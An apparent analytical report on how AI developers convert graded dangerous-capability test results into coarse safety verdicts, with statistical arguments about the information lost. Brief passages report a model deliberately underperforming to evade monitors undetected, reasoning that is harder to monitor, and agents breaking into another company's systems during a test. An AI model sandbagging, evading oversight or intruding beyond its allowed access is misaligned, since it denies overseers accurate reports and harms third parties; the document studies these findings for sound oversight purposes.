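# Pass-fail verdicts in AI safety evaluation and the information they lose

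## How test results become a safety verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and speeding up AI research. The results come in degrees; for example, a model might solve 40 or 90 per cent of the tasks, or an expert might find its advice slightly or very useful. Most people hear only the company's verdict that the model has or has not reached a level of ability the company described in advance, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

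A safety verdict sorts graded evidence, meaning findings that come in degrees, into a few categories, or in the extreme case just pass and fail. The evaluator, who may be company staff or an outside body, judges a model's risk and reports the judgement. The categories usually come from a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules for which safeguards its models require if they have certain dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, in an edition that predates the 2026 revisions.

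These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from risk thresholds, which refer to the probability and severity of harm. The distinction matters because a very capable model whose safeguards hold may pose less risk than a weaker model whose safeguards fail.

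### One assessment from test to decision

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September 2026, had four steps that also appear in other assessments. Tests and expert judgement produced graded evidence, the evaluator formed a view of the risk, the company reported that view as a verdict, and readers acted on the verdict.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, staff choose in advance a score that would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. People then check the results through slower work, such as expert attacks on real software. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy, staff treat any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools may later improve the same model's performance.

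OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability, and OpenAI worried that the test material had appeared in Astra's training data. Staff therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two "zero-days", flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox, and in the operating system it started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control.

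Someone then has to interpret the test results. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The expert work that OpenAI describes concerns one browser and one operating system, but the first condition requires success across many systems. A person has to judge how far the successes generalise, because no score can settle that. OpenAI's policy explicitly allows for this by basing the determination on "holistic judgment" about all the evidence.

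At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for more research instead. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This was a cannot-rule-out determination, a decision to treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the evidence does not show that it is still below it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra meets the threshold.

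The same announcement also contained the verdict that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the company could release the model. This verdict was also based on graded evidence. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Whether 91.5 per cent is enough depends on the other layers of defence, who is attacking and how much damage one successful attack can do. Readers can't learn the refusal rate or any of these conditions from the word "sufficiently".

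OpenAI's leadership was the first to act on the August determination. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the company's new security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the verdict and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

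For customers, the verdict meant restrictions. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and warned other users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. The wider public learned of the verdict through the press. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) includes it in the headline and opens with OpenAI's one-sentence explanation of what Critical means.

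A regulator checking whether a company followed its own rules can learn a lot from the verdict, because the rules use the same categories. But an insurer pricing cover against cyberattacks needs to know how often attacks will succeed and how much they will cost, and a "Critical" rating provides neither number.

### Who issues verdicts, and in what form

OpenAI's scale has two named levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical opens a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well. OpenAI dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, saying they had played no part in running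 the policy. The scale therefore no longer distinguishes a model that is useless for causing severe harm from one that is nearly dangerous.

In that text, OpenAI expected to revise the policy before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced its plan to revise the policy on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the cannot-rule-out determination on Astra. By 28 September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

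Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. These are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, made the scale finer by adding Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at lower ability. The company also uses "alert thresholds" to signal that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches no Critical or Tracked level, its risk automatically counts as acceptable. If it does reach one, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering the model's safeguards, the scope of the release and, in cases of misuse, what comparable models already offer the public. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows this structure, assessing the two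 kinds of level separately in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic bases its thresholds more on arguments than on test scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, the company sets out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to meet the whole standard regardless of what competitors do. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report in which it argues for an overall level of risk across its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

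Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must also decide whether a model's "systemic" risks are acceptable. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a public summary released on 28 May 2026 for the Code and for California's law on frontier AI, describes how OpenAI decides. The company sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It then asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable with a margin for error. If not, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added further protection. If so, staff write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

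The top cyber tier is worded almost exactly like OpenAI's Critical threshold, so the two documents use the same level of capability for harms of very different size. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The systemic risks in the newer document start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI also explains there that cannot-rule-out determinations arise because some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that the model is above it.

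Outside evaluators mostly contribute findings and commentary, while company executives make the final decision on release. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers who read a nearly complete risk report and comment publicly, without applying a pass mark, on its reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims and ways to reduce the risk.

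### Messages, pooling and cheap talk

Economists have for decades studied what happens when one party knows more than another and has to describe what it knows. Three of their terms are useful here, and the example of a plumber can explain them.

Suppose a plumber inspects the boilers of two houses in October and puts the chance of a breakdown before spring at 2 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. She tells both owners, "It should last the winter." That sentence is her message, which is what the informed party says, as distinct from what it knows. She is pooling, which means sending the same message in different situations, so that the reader cannot tell them apart. Her message is also cheap talk, which means that the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the reader cannot verify it.

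How much the pooling matters depends on the owner. One who would keep the old boiler at either a 2 or a 15 per cent risk loses nothing. An owner with a newborn baby might have replaced it at 15 per cent, so leaving out the number could change that owner's decision. The plumber's motive is a separate matter. She may want to spare people a lecture on probability, or she may fear that the owner will call a rival.

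OpenAI announced a verdict of "cannot rule out" for Astra in August and "meets" in September. Both verdicts lead to stricter safeguards, so if OpenAI had announced only the safeguards, readers could not have told the uncertain verdict from the definite one.

Safety verdicts only partly fit the definition of cheap talk. A company that declares a model Critical is obliged by its own policy to spend money and time on protection, while declaring that a model has not reached a threshold requires neither at that moment. Outsiders with access to a released model can also verify some claims by running their own tests. Checking a judgement about an unreleased model, or about how safeguards work inside the company, is much harder for them.

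### Three separate questions

People who call safety reports too coarse may mean different things, and evidence for one complaint often doesn't support another.

A verdict nearly always loses information, because it sorts many possible findings into a few categories. OpenAI's scale, for example, stops at Critical, so a later model that is far better at hacking than Astra would get the same label. It is harder to tell whether any reader would have decided differently with the missing detail.

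Companies publish much more than the verdict, so information it leaves out may still be public. The label alone, for example, badly understates what OpenAI disclosed about Astra. The *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, has the word "Critical" at the top, but further down OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, an unwelcome finding that the label does not cover. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI also published the full system card, a much longer record of the tests, and amended it twice in September (OpenAI, 2026).

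A long publication can still leave out what a particular reader needs. OpenAI states in its governance framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, but its 1 September announcement gives no such estimate for Astra. Anthropic has a usable test for such omissions, calling a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

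When the rules require a yes-or-no answer, even an evaluator with nothing to hide will give one, so the short answer reveals nothing about motive. A coarse report is more suspicious when the evaluator was free to say more. Companies are harder to judge because they write the rules they apply. For example, OpenAI's staff can choose between only two named levels, which OpenAI itself selected.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024, mostly before the current policies took their present form. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. They also agreed that companies should not set the thresholds alone. The survey collected opinions about incentives from people who agreed to answer questions on thresholds,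 so it doesn't measure how any evaluator behaved. Measuring that would require comparing what an evaluator knew with what it published, in a case where the rules allowed it to publish more.

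## How much information a coarse verdict discards

The detail that a safety verdict leaves out matters only to readers who would have made a different decision had they known it. Simple arithmetic shows how much those readers lose, and researchers in medicine, climate communication and political forecasting have measured the losses from coarse categories in practice.

### Why a verdict can't beat the evidence behind it

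The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for everyone who might use it. Suppose that a reader wants to know some fact $s$, such as whether a model can break into a hardened system, and that a test gives the result $d$ with probability $\sigma(d\mid s)$. Somebody then replaces each result with a new report $d'$, following a rule that depends on $d$ but not on the fact itself. In the notation of *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), $\kappa(d,d')$ is the probability that result $d$ becomes report $d'$, and the new report has the probabilities

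$$\sigma'(d'\mid s)=\sum_d \kappa(d,d')\,\sigma(d\mid s),\qquad \sum_{d'}\kappa(d,d')=1.$$

Statisticians call the new report a garbling of the old one. A pass-fail verdict is an especially simple garbling, in which $\kappa$ is 1 if the score falls in a category and 0 if it doesn't. The rule involves no chance, but it gives different scores the same verdict.

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling to the choices of a Bayesian decision-maker, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the action with the best expected result. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, every such person can do at least as well with report A as with report B exactly when B is a garbling of A. Anyone who has the score can work out the verdict, so having the score can't leave them worse off. More surprisingly, if B is not a garbling of A, some possible reader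 would rather have B. Sherman and Stein proved this equivalence for tests with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

Information theory has a similar result, the data-processing inequality. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If $I(S;D)$ is the number of bits by which the score $D$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about the fact $S$, and an evaluator derives the verdict $V$ from the score alone, then

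$$I(S;V)\le I(S;D).$$

Both results compare a verdict with all the evidence behind it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs expert findings as well as test scores, so outsiders may learn something from its verdict that they couldn't get from any single published score. The results also depend on readers using detail correctly and on evaluators finding the same things whatever the reporting format. If either assumption fails, coarse grades can be more informative than detailed ones.

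### What the loss costs a reader

Counting bits doesn't show whether anyone decides worse. For that, economists calculate the value of information, which is how much better a person's decisions turn out, on average, with a report than without it. If a reader who takes action $a$ gets a benefit $u(a,s)$, the value of report $D$ is

$$\sum_d P(d)\,\max_a E[u(a,s)\mid d]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a,s)],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected, or average, result. The first part is what the reader gets by choosing the best action after each possible report. The second part is what the reader gets by choosing once, with no report. A report that would never change the reader's action has a value of zero, however many bits it carries.

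Suppose a model has a 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 8 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and all four figures are equally likely before testing. The evaluator finds out which figure is right. The company has a threshold of 1 per cent, so it announces "below" for the two lower figures and "above" for the two higher ones. The verdict gives readers 1 of the 2 bits of information in the exact figure. Suppose also that an incident does 100 units of harm and a reader can buy a safeguard that prevents all of it.

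Without the safeguard, the expected harm is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 8 units, so a reader should buy the safeguard whenever that figure exceeds its price. If the price is 1 unit, a reader with the exact probability buys when it is 2 or 8 per cent and accepts the risk otherwise, at an average cost of (0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.65 units. A reader with only the verdict buys after "above" and not after "below", and so makes the same purchases at the same average cost.

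If the safeguard costs 4 units, a reader who knows the exact probability buys it only at 8 per cent, for an average expected loss of (0.1 + 0.5 + 2 + 4)/4 = 1.65 units. A reader who sees only the verdict "above" does best to buy it, because 2 and 8 per cent are equally likely and the expected harm is 5 units. But in half of those cases, the reader spends 4 units to avoid an expected harm of 2. This raises the average expected loss to (0.1 + 0.5 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.15 units, 0.5 more than with the exact probability.

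The table also includes a reader with a very cheap safeguard and one with a more expensive safeguard. Each cost is an average that includes the safeguard and the expected harm.

| Price of the safeguard | Cost with no report | Cost with the verdict | Cost with the exact probability | Loss from having only the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
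| 4 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 0.50 |

Each reader has a cut-off, the probability at which the safeguard becomes worth its cost. It is 1 per cent for someone whose safeguard costs 1 unit and 4 per cent for someone whose safeguard costs 4. A verdict is enough for readers whose cut-off is close to the threshold. Here, that means any cut-off between 0.5 and 2 per cent, because none of the possible probabilities lies between those two figures. The only other readers who lose nothing are those who would act the same way whatever the evaluator found, such as someone whose safeguard costs 10 units.

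Moving the threshold helps some readers and hurts others. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the reader who pays 4 units would do as well as if they knew the exact probability, but the average cost for the reader who pays 1 unit would rise from 0.65 to 0.90. Neither verdict is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. If the company used both thresholds to report three grades, the readers who pay 1, 4 and 6 units would all have the information they need to decide.

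The number of bits lost is a poor guide to how much value each reader loses. The verdict keeps half of the information about which of the four probabilities is right, and about 70 per cent of the information about whether an incident will happen (0.019 of 0.026 bits). But it keeps all of the value for the reader who pays 1 unit, half for the reader who pays 4, and none for the other two.

The example also makes the verdict look more useful than it would be in practice, because its readers know which probabilities are possible and how common each one is. Real readers have to guess how far above the line a model is likely to be. If the reader for whom the safeguard costs 4 units assumed that models above the line always have a 2 per cent risk, that reader would never buy it and would do no better than with no report.

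### Scores on a continuous scale

Some readers, such as insurers, set a price instead of making a yes-or-no choice, so any error in the estimated risk becomes an error in the price. In the example, an insurer that sees only the verdict and charges the expected harm would charge 5 units for every model above the line, which is 3 units too much for a model at 2 per cent and 3 too little for one at 8 per cent.

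A natural measure of the loss for such readers is the share of the variance in scores that the categories preserve. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. By this measure, the best guess for a reader who knows only a model's category is the average score in that category. That guess reflects the differences between categories but not those within them.

Suppose that models' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at $t$ leaves a share $p$ of the models above it, and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the curve at that point. The average score is $\varphi(t)/p$ above the threshold and $-\varphi(t)/(1-p)$ below it, so the variance that survives is

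$$p\left(\frac{\varphi(t)}{p}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(\frac{\varphi(t)}{1-p}\right)^2=\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

For a split at the mean, $p$ is one half and $\varphi(0)$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent. For a threshold that only the top 5 per cent of models reach, $t$ is 1.645 and $\varphi(t)$ is 0.103, which gives about 22 per cent.

Adding grades recovers most of the loss. One can find the best scale for a given number of grades by starting with any cut-offs, calculating the average score in each grade, moving each cut-off to the midpoint between the neighbouring averages, and repeating until the cut-offs stop moving. With five grades, they settle at about 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

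| Scale | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail, top 1 per cent pass | 7% |
| Pass-fail, top 5 per cent pass | 22% |
| Pass-fail, split at the mean | 64% |
| Best three grades | 81% |
| Best four grades | 88% |
| Best five grades | 92% |

A threshold for rare abilities gives little information about most models. If a reader learns only that a model is not in the top 5 per cent, the standard deviation of its possible scores is still 90 per cent of what it was before. Similarly, a pass gives little information once nearly every new model passes. This measure, however, counts an error about two harmless models as heavily as an equal error about two dangerous ones. A reader who only wants to know which models are in the top 5 per cent gets a complete answer from the verdict.

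The same arithmetic applies in medicine, where researchers often divide patients into two groups, such as those with high and low blood pressure, before analysing the data. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn that splitting at the median weakens a study as much as discarding a third of its data. That is close to the 36 per cent of variance lost by splitting at the mean in the calculation above. Altman and Royston add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

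They also give an example from research on primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Researchers built a statistical model to predict how patients would fare, partly from the level of bilirubin in their blood. The model explained 31 per cent more of the variability in the data when it used the full range of bilirubin levels than when it split them at the median. This is one carefully developed model for one disease, so the figure shows that the loss can be large in practice, but not how large it usually is.

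Altman and Royston describe two further problems that apply equally to safety tests. A cut-off makes two similar patients just on either side of it look very different, and it hides the differences within each group. Researchers who try several cut-offs and keep the one with the most striking result will also probably exaggerate the effect. OpenAI's staff guard against this second problem when they choose the indicative score for an automated test in advance.

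### Combining several verdicts

The loss grows when a reader must combine several reports. Suppose many evaluators test the same model and their scores form a bell curve around its true level. If they publish their scores, a reader can average them to estimate that level. If they publish only passes and fails, a reader who knows how widely the scores vary can still estimate the level from the share of passes, but less accurately.

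The formula for surviving variance also converts verdicts into an equivalent number of scores, if $t$ now stands for the distance between the model's true level and the threshold. When the model is exactly on the threshold, 100 verdicts are as useful as 64 scores. When it is 1.645 standard deviations away, they are as useful as 22 scores, and at 3 standard deviations, one or two. At that distance almost every evaluator gives the same verdict, so the reader can be sure which side of the threshold the model is on but has almost no idea how far away it is.

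Verdicts can also point in the wrong direction when evaluators have different evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Three evaluators run unrelated tests, and each gets a result three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Each evaluator's odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If each fails a model only above 50 per cent, all three will pass it, even though their combined results raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent.

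But together the three results multiply the odds by 27, raising them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. A reader who sees three passes would reasonably become less worried, although the combined evidence should make them much more worried. If the evaluators had published their probabilities and their common starting point, anyone could have done this calculation. It requires the tests to be independent. If all three evaluators had used the same tasks, they would mostly have been counting the same evidence three times.

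Small risks can also add up across models. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing an incident. All 20 pass if the threshold is 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one incident is $1-0.991^{20}$, or about 17 per cent. If each model had a 0.1 per cent chance instead, the chance of at least one incident would be about 2 per cent. The public would see the same 20 passes in both cases.

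One way to avoid these errors is to combine the evidence first and sort it into categories afterwards. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, states that categories are necessary for decisions but not for statistical analysis. Likewise, a company can make a yes-or-no release decision without asking each evaluator for a yes or no.

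### When the categories are words

Some verdicts are words for probability or risk, such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low". These words merge different findings and can mislead readers who don't know what range the writer meant each word to cover.

In 1961 the American military chiefs privately put the chance that an invasion by Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

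Experiments show that such misunderstandings are common even when the writer has defined the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means below 33 per cent and "very unlikely" below 10 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate which probability the writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the official scale, and some saw a numerical range next to each word.

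In the groups that read sentences without numbers, the median estimate was 33 per cent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", more than three times the official maximum for "very unlikely". When the sentences also gave the official range, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17 per cent, and the share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53 to 41 per cent. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", officially above 90 per cent, to mean less than 70 per cent.

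The wording of the sentences may have made the results for the "unlikely" terms worse than they would be in ordinary use. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples, and several of their "unlikely" sentences contain a double negative. One says it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some participants may have misunderstood these sentences.

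The same pattern appeared in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, summarised in Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). In all 25 samples, people took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the writers intended. Adding numbers helped again, although Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study for the news site SciDev.Net, give the improvement in correct readings as only 27 to 40 per cent. Budescu told them that participants may have mixed in their own views of how probable the events were.

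Readers can't easily correct for this by learning how other people use a word such as "likely". According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person uses such words fairly consistently but that usage differs widely between people. Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, which define "likely" as 66 to 90 per cent (European Food Safety Authority), 66 to 100 per cent (IPCC) and 60 to 90 per cent (NATO).

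A table of definitions elsewhere in the document is a weak remedy, because such guidelines are often ignored, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*. Words for low risk are an especially serious problem for AI safety. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools studies in which people took "rare" to mean a 10 per cent risk on average, higher than any of the four probabilities in the worked example.

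### Whether finer numbers are false precision

Many analysts defend coarse reports by arguing that finer ones would imply knowledge that nobody has. If an expert can't distinguish a 60 per cent chance from a 70 per cent one, the exact number only makes a guess look scientific. Blackwell's theorem doesn't resolve this objection because, although a rational reader could discount meaningless digits, real readers may believe them.

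Researchers can test this objection, however, by rounding a large number of old forecasts and checking whether the errors grow. Suppose a forecaster gives some events a 67 per cent chance and others a 73 per cent chance. If both kinds of event happen 70 per cent of the time, the difference was noise, and rounding both forecasts to 70 per cent will make them more accurate. If they happen 67 and 73 per cent of the time respectively, the difference was real, and rounding will make the forecasts less accurate.

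Friedman and colleagues did this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 people who answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

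They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category. With three equal categories, like low, medium and high confidence, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83.3 per cent. They also tried two categories, seven equal ones, and the seven terms on the official American intelligence scale, which has narrower categories at both ends. The table shows the percentage by which Brier scores worsened, with the mean across questions before the slash and the median after it. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 per cent of participants each year.

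| Scale | Everyone | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31.4 / 22.1 | 15.0 / 9.9 | 562.0 / 141.7 |
| Three categories | 11.8 / 7.3 | 5.9 / 3.6 | 236.1 / 54.7 |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 40.4 / 10.2 |
| Official seven terms | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 6.1 / 1.7 |

Rounding forecasts to two or three categories clearly made them less accurate, even for the least skilled group, so the lost detail was not just noise. The percentage increases in error were enormous for superforecasters partly because their errors were so small to begin with: their median Brier score was 0.032, which a small increase can double. Rounding to midpoints also moves some forecasts a long way on a two-category scale, where 99 per cent becomes 75. But the results held when the researchers instead rounded to the average of the actual forecasts in each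 category.

The table also supports a more modest version of the objection. Rounding to seven categories lost most forecasters very little accuracy, which fits the calculation for the bell curve, where five well-chosen grades keep 92 per cent of the variance. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories at which rounding no longer made the typical forecast measurably less accurate. That number averaged 6.1 across questions, but was more than seven for 42 per cent of them. The average superforecaster could use about 11. In practice a seven-term scale would probably lose more than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that readers know what each term means, and the IPCC experiments show that they often don't.

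The skill of making fine distinctions also seems partly teachable. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of probability training could use about 0.6 more categories than others of similar accuracy. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Safety evaluators mostly deal with very small probabilities, and the evidence on rounding these is mixed. When the researchers looked only at forecasts below 14 or above 86 per cent and rounded them to seven equal categories, error under the Brier score for all forecasters rose by 3.4 per cent on average but fell by 0.5 per cent at the median. Under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding improved accuracy by 1.1 per cent on average and 7.5 per cent at the median, apparently because it reduced the effect of many ordinary forecasters' overconfidence. For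 superforecasters, however, rounding increased error under the Brier score by 86 per cent on average.

The lowest of the seven equal categories covers everything from 0 to 14 per cent. All four probabilities in the worked example would fall into it, although the highest is 80 times the lowest. An evaluator with a good record of estimating low probabilities would discard a lot of information by using this category, but an overconfident one might mislead readers less.

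It is hard to know which kind of evaluator a safety team is. The tournament questions had clear answers and closed an average of 76 days after a forecast, so researchers could check hundreds of thousands of predictions. Severe AI incidents are too rare and too poorly defined for that kind of checking. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a case study from a coronary care unit, raises a similar concern about medical data with few bad outcomes. It defends thresholds that doctors set in advance, because finer models may need more data than exist. Safety evaluators could still build a track record on questions that get answers within months, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard by a certain date.

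Even an evaluator with no track record can give a range instead of a falsely exact number or a bare verdict. Budescu and colleagues recommend numerical ranges whose width matches the strength of the evidence. In their study, participants who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges for "very likely", about half as wide as those other participants gave (11 percentage points instead of 23). An evaluator who thinks that a risk is between 0.5 and 8 per cent can publish that range, and a reader whose cut-off is 4 per cent will then know that the evidence doesn't settle the decision.

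## How AI companies declare that a threshold is or is not crossed

AI companies seldom publish a range like that. They usually announce that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or describe the remaining risk in a word or two. Anthropic is the most useful company to study because it has logged every change to its rules since 2023 and explained at length how it reached several difficult verdicts.

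### The old rule and the verdict on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required its tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the danger level, measured in training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. From October 2024 on, staff had to rely on judgement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

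Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, tied a model's release to bundles of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 included training the model to refuse harmful requests and securing it against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model from theft by most attackers. A model far enough below every threshold could be released under ASL-2. A model above a threshold needed ASL-3 and a further assessment to confirm that it didn't need stronger safeguards.

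Under the policy, Anthropic would also "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the main tests was a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

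Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its new policy, gives the results. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, which Anthropic counts as a 2.53-fold improvement. Its threshold for requiring ASL-3 was a 2.8-fold improvement. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11 points, a 1.7-fold improvement.

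Both models therefore scored below the threshold, but Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 only for Sonnet 4. This may be because a 2.8-fold improvement on 25 per cent, which is 70 per cent, lies within the margin of error for Opus 4 (50 to 76) but well outside that for Sonnet 4 (31 to 53). The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, yet every participant in the trial made critical mistakes.

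This determination grouped dangerous models with models that nobody has shown to be safe. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had warned that there could be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk.

Suppose a company rules out a threshold only when it puts the chance that a model has crossed it below 5 per cent. It then treats a model at 6 per cent the same as one at 95 per cent. This is sensible if the only decision is whether to add safeguards, because a catastrophe would be so much worse than the burden of safeguards that they are worth having in both cases. But a health agency deciding how urgently to prepare for a biological attack would respond very differently to 6 and 95 per cent, and it can't tell from the determination which is closer to the truth.

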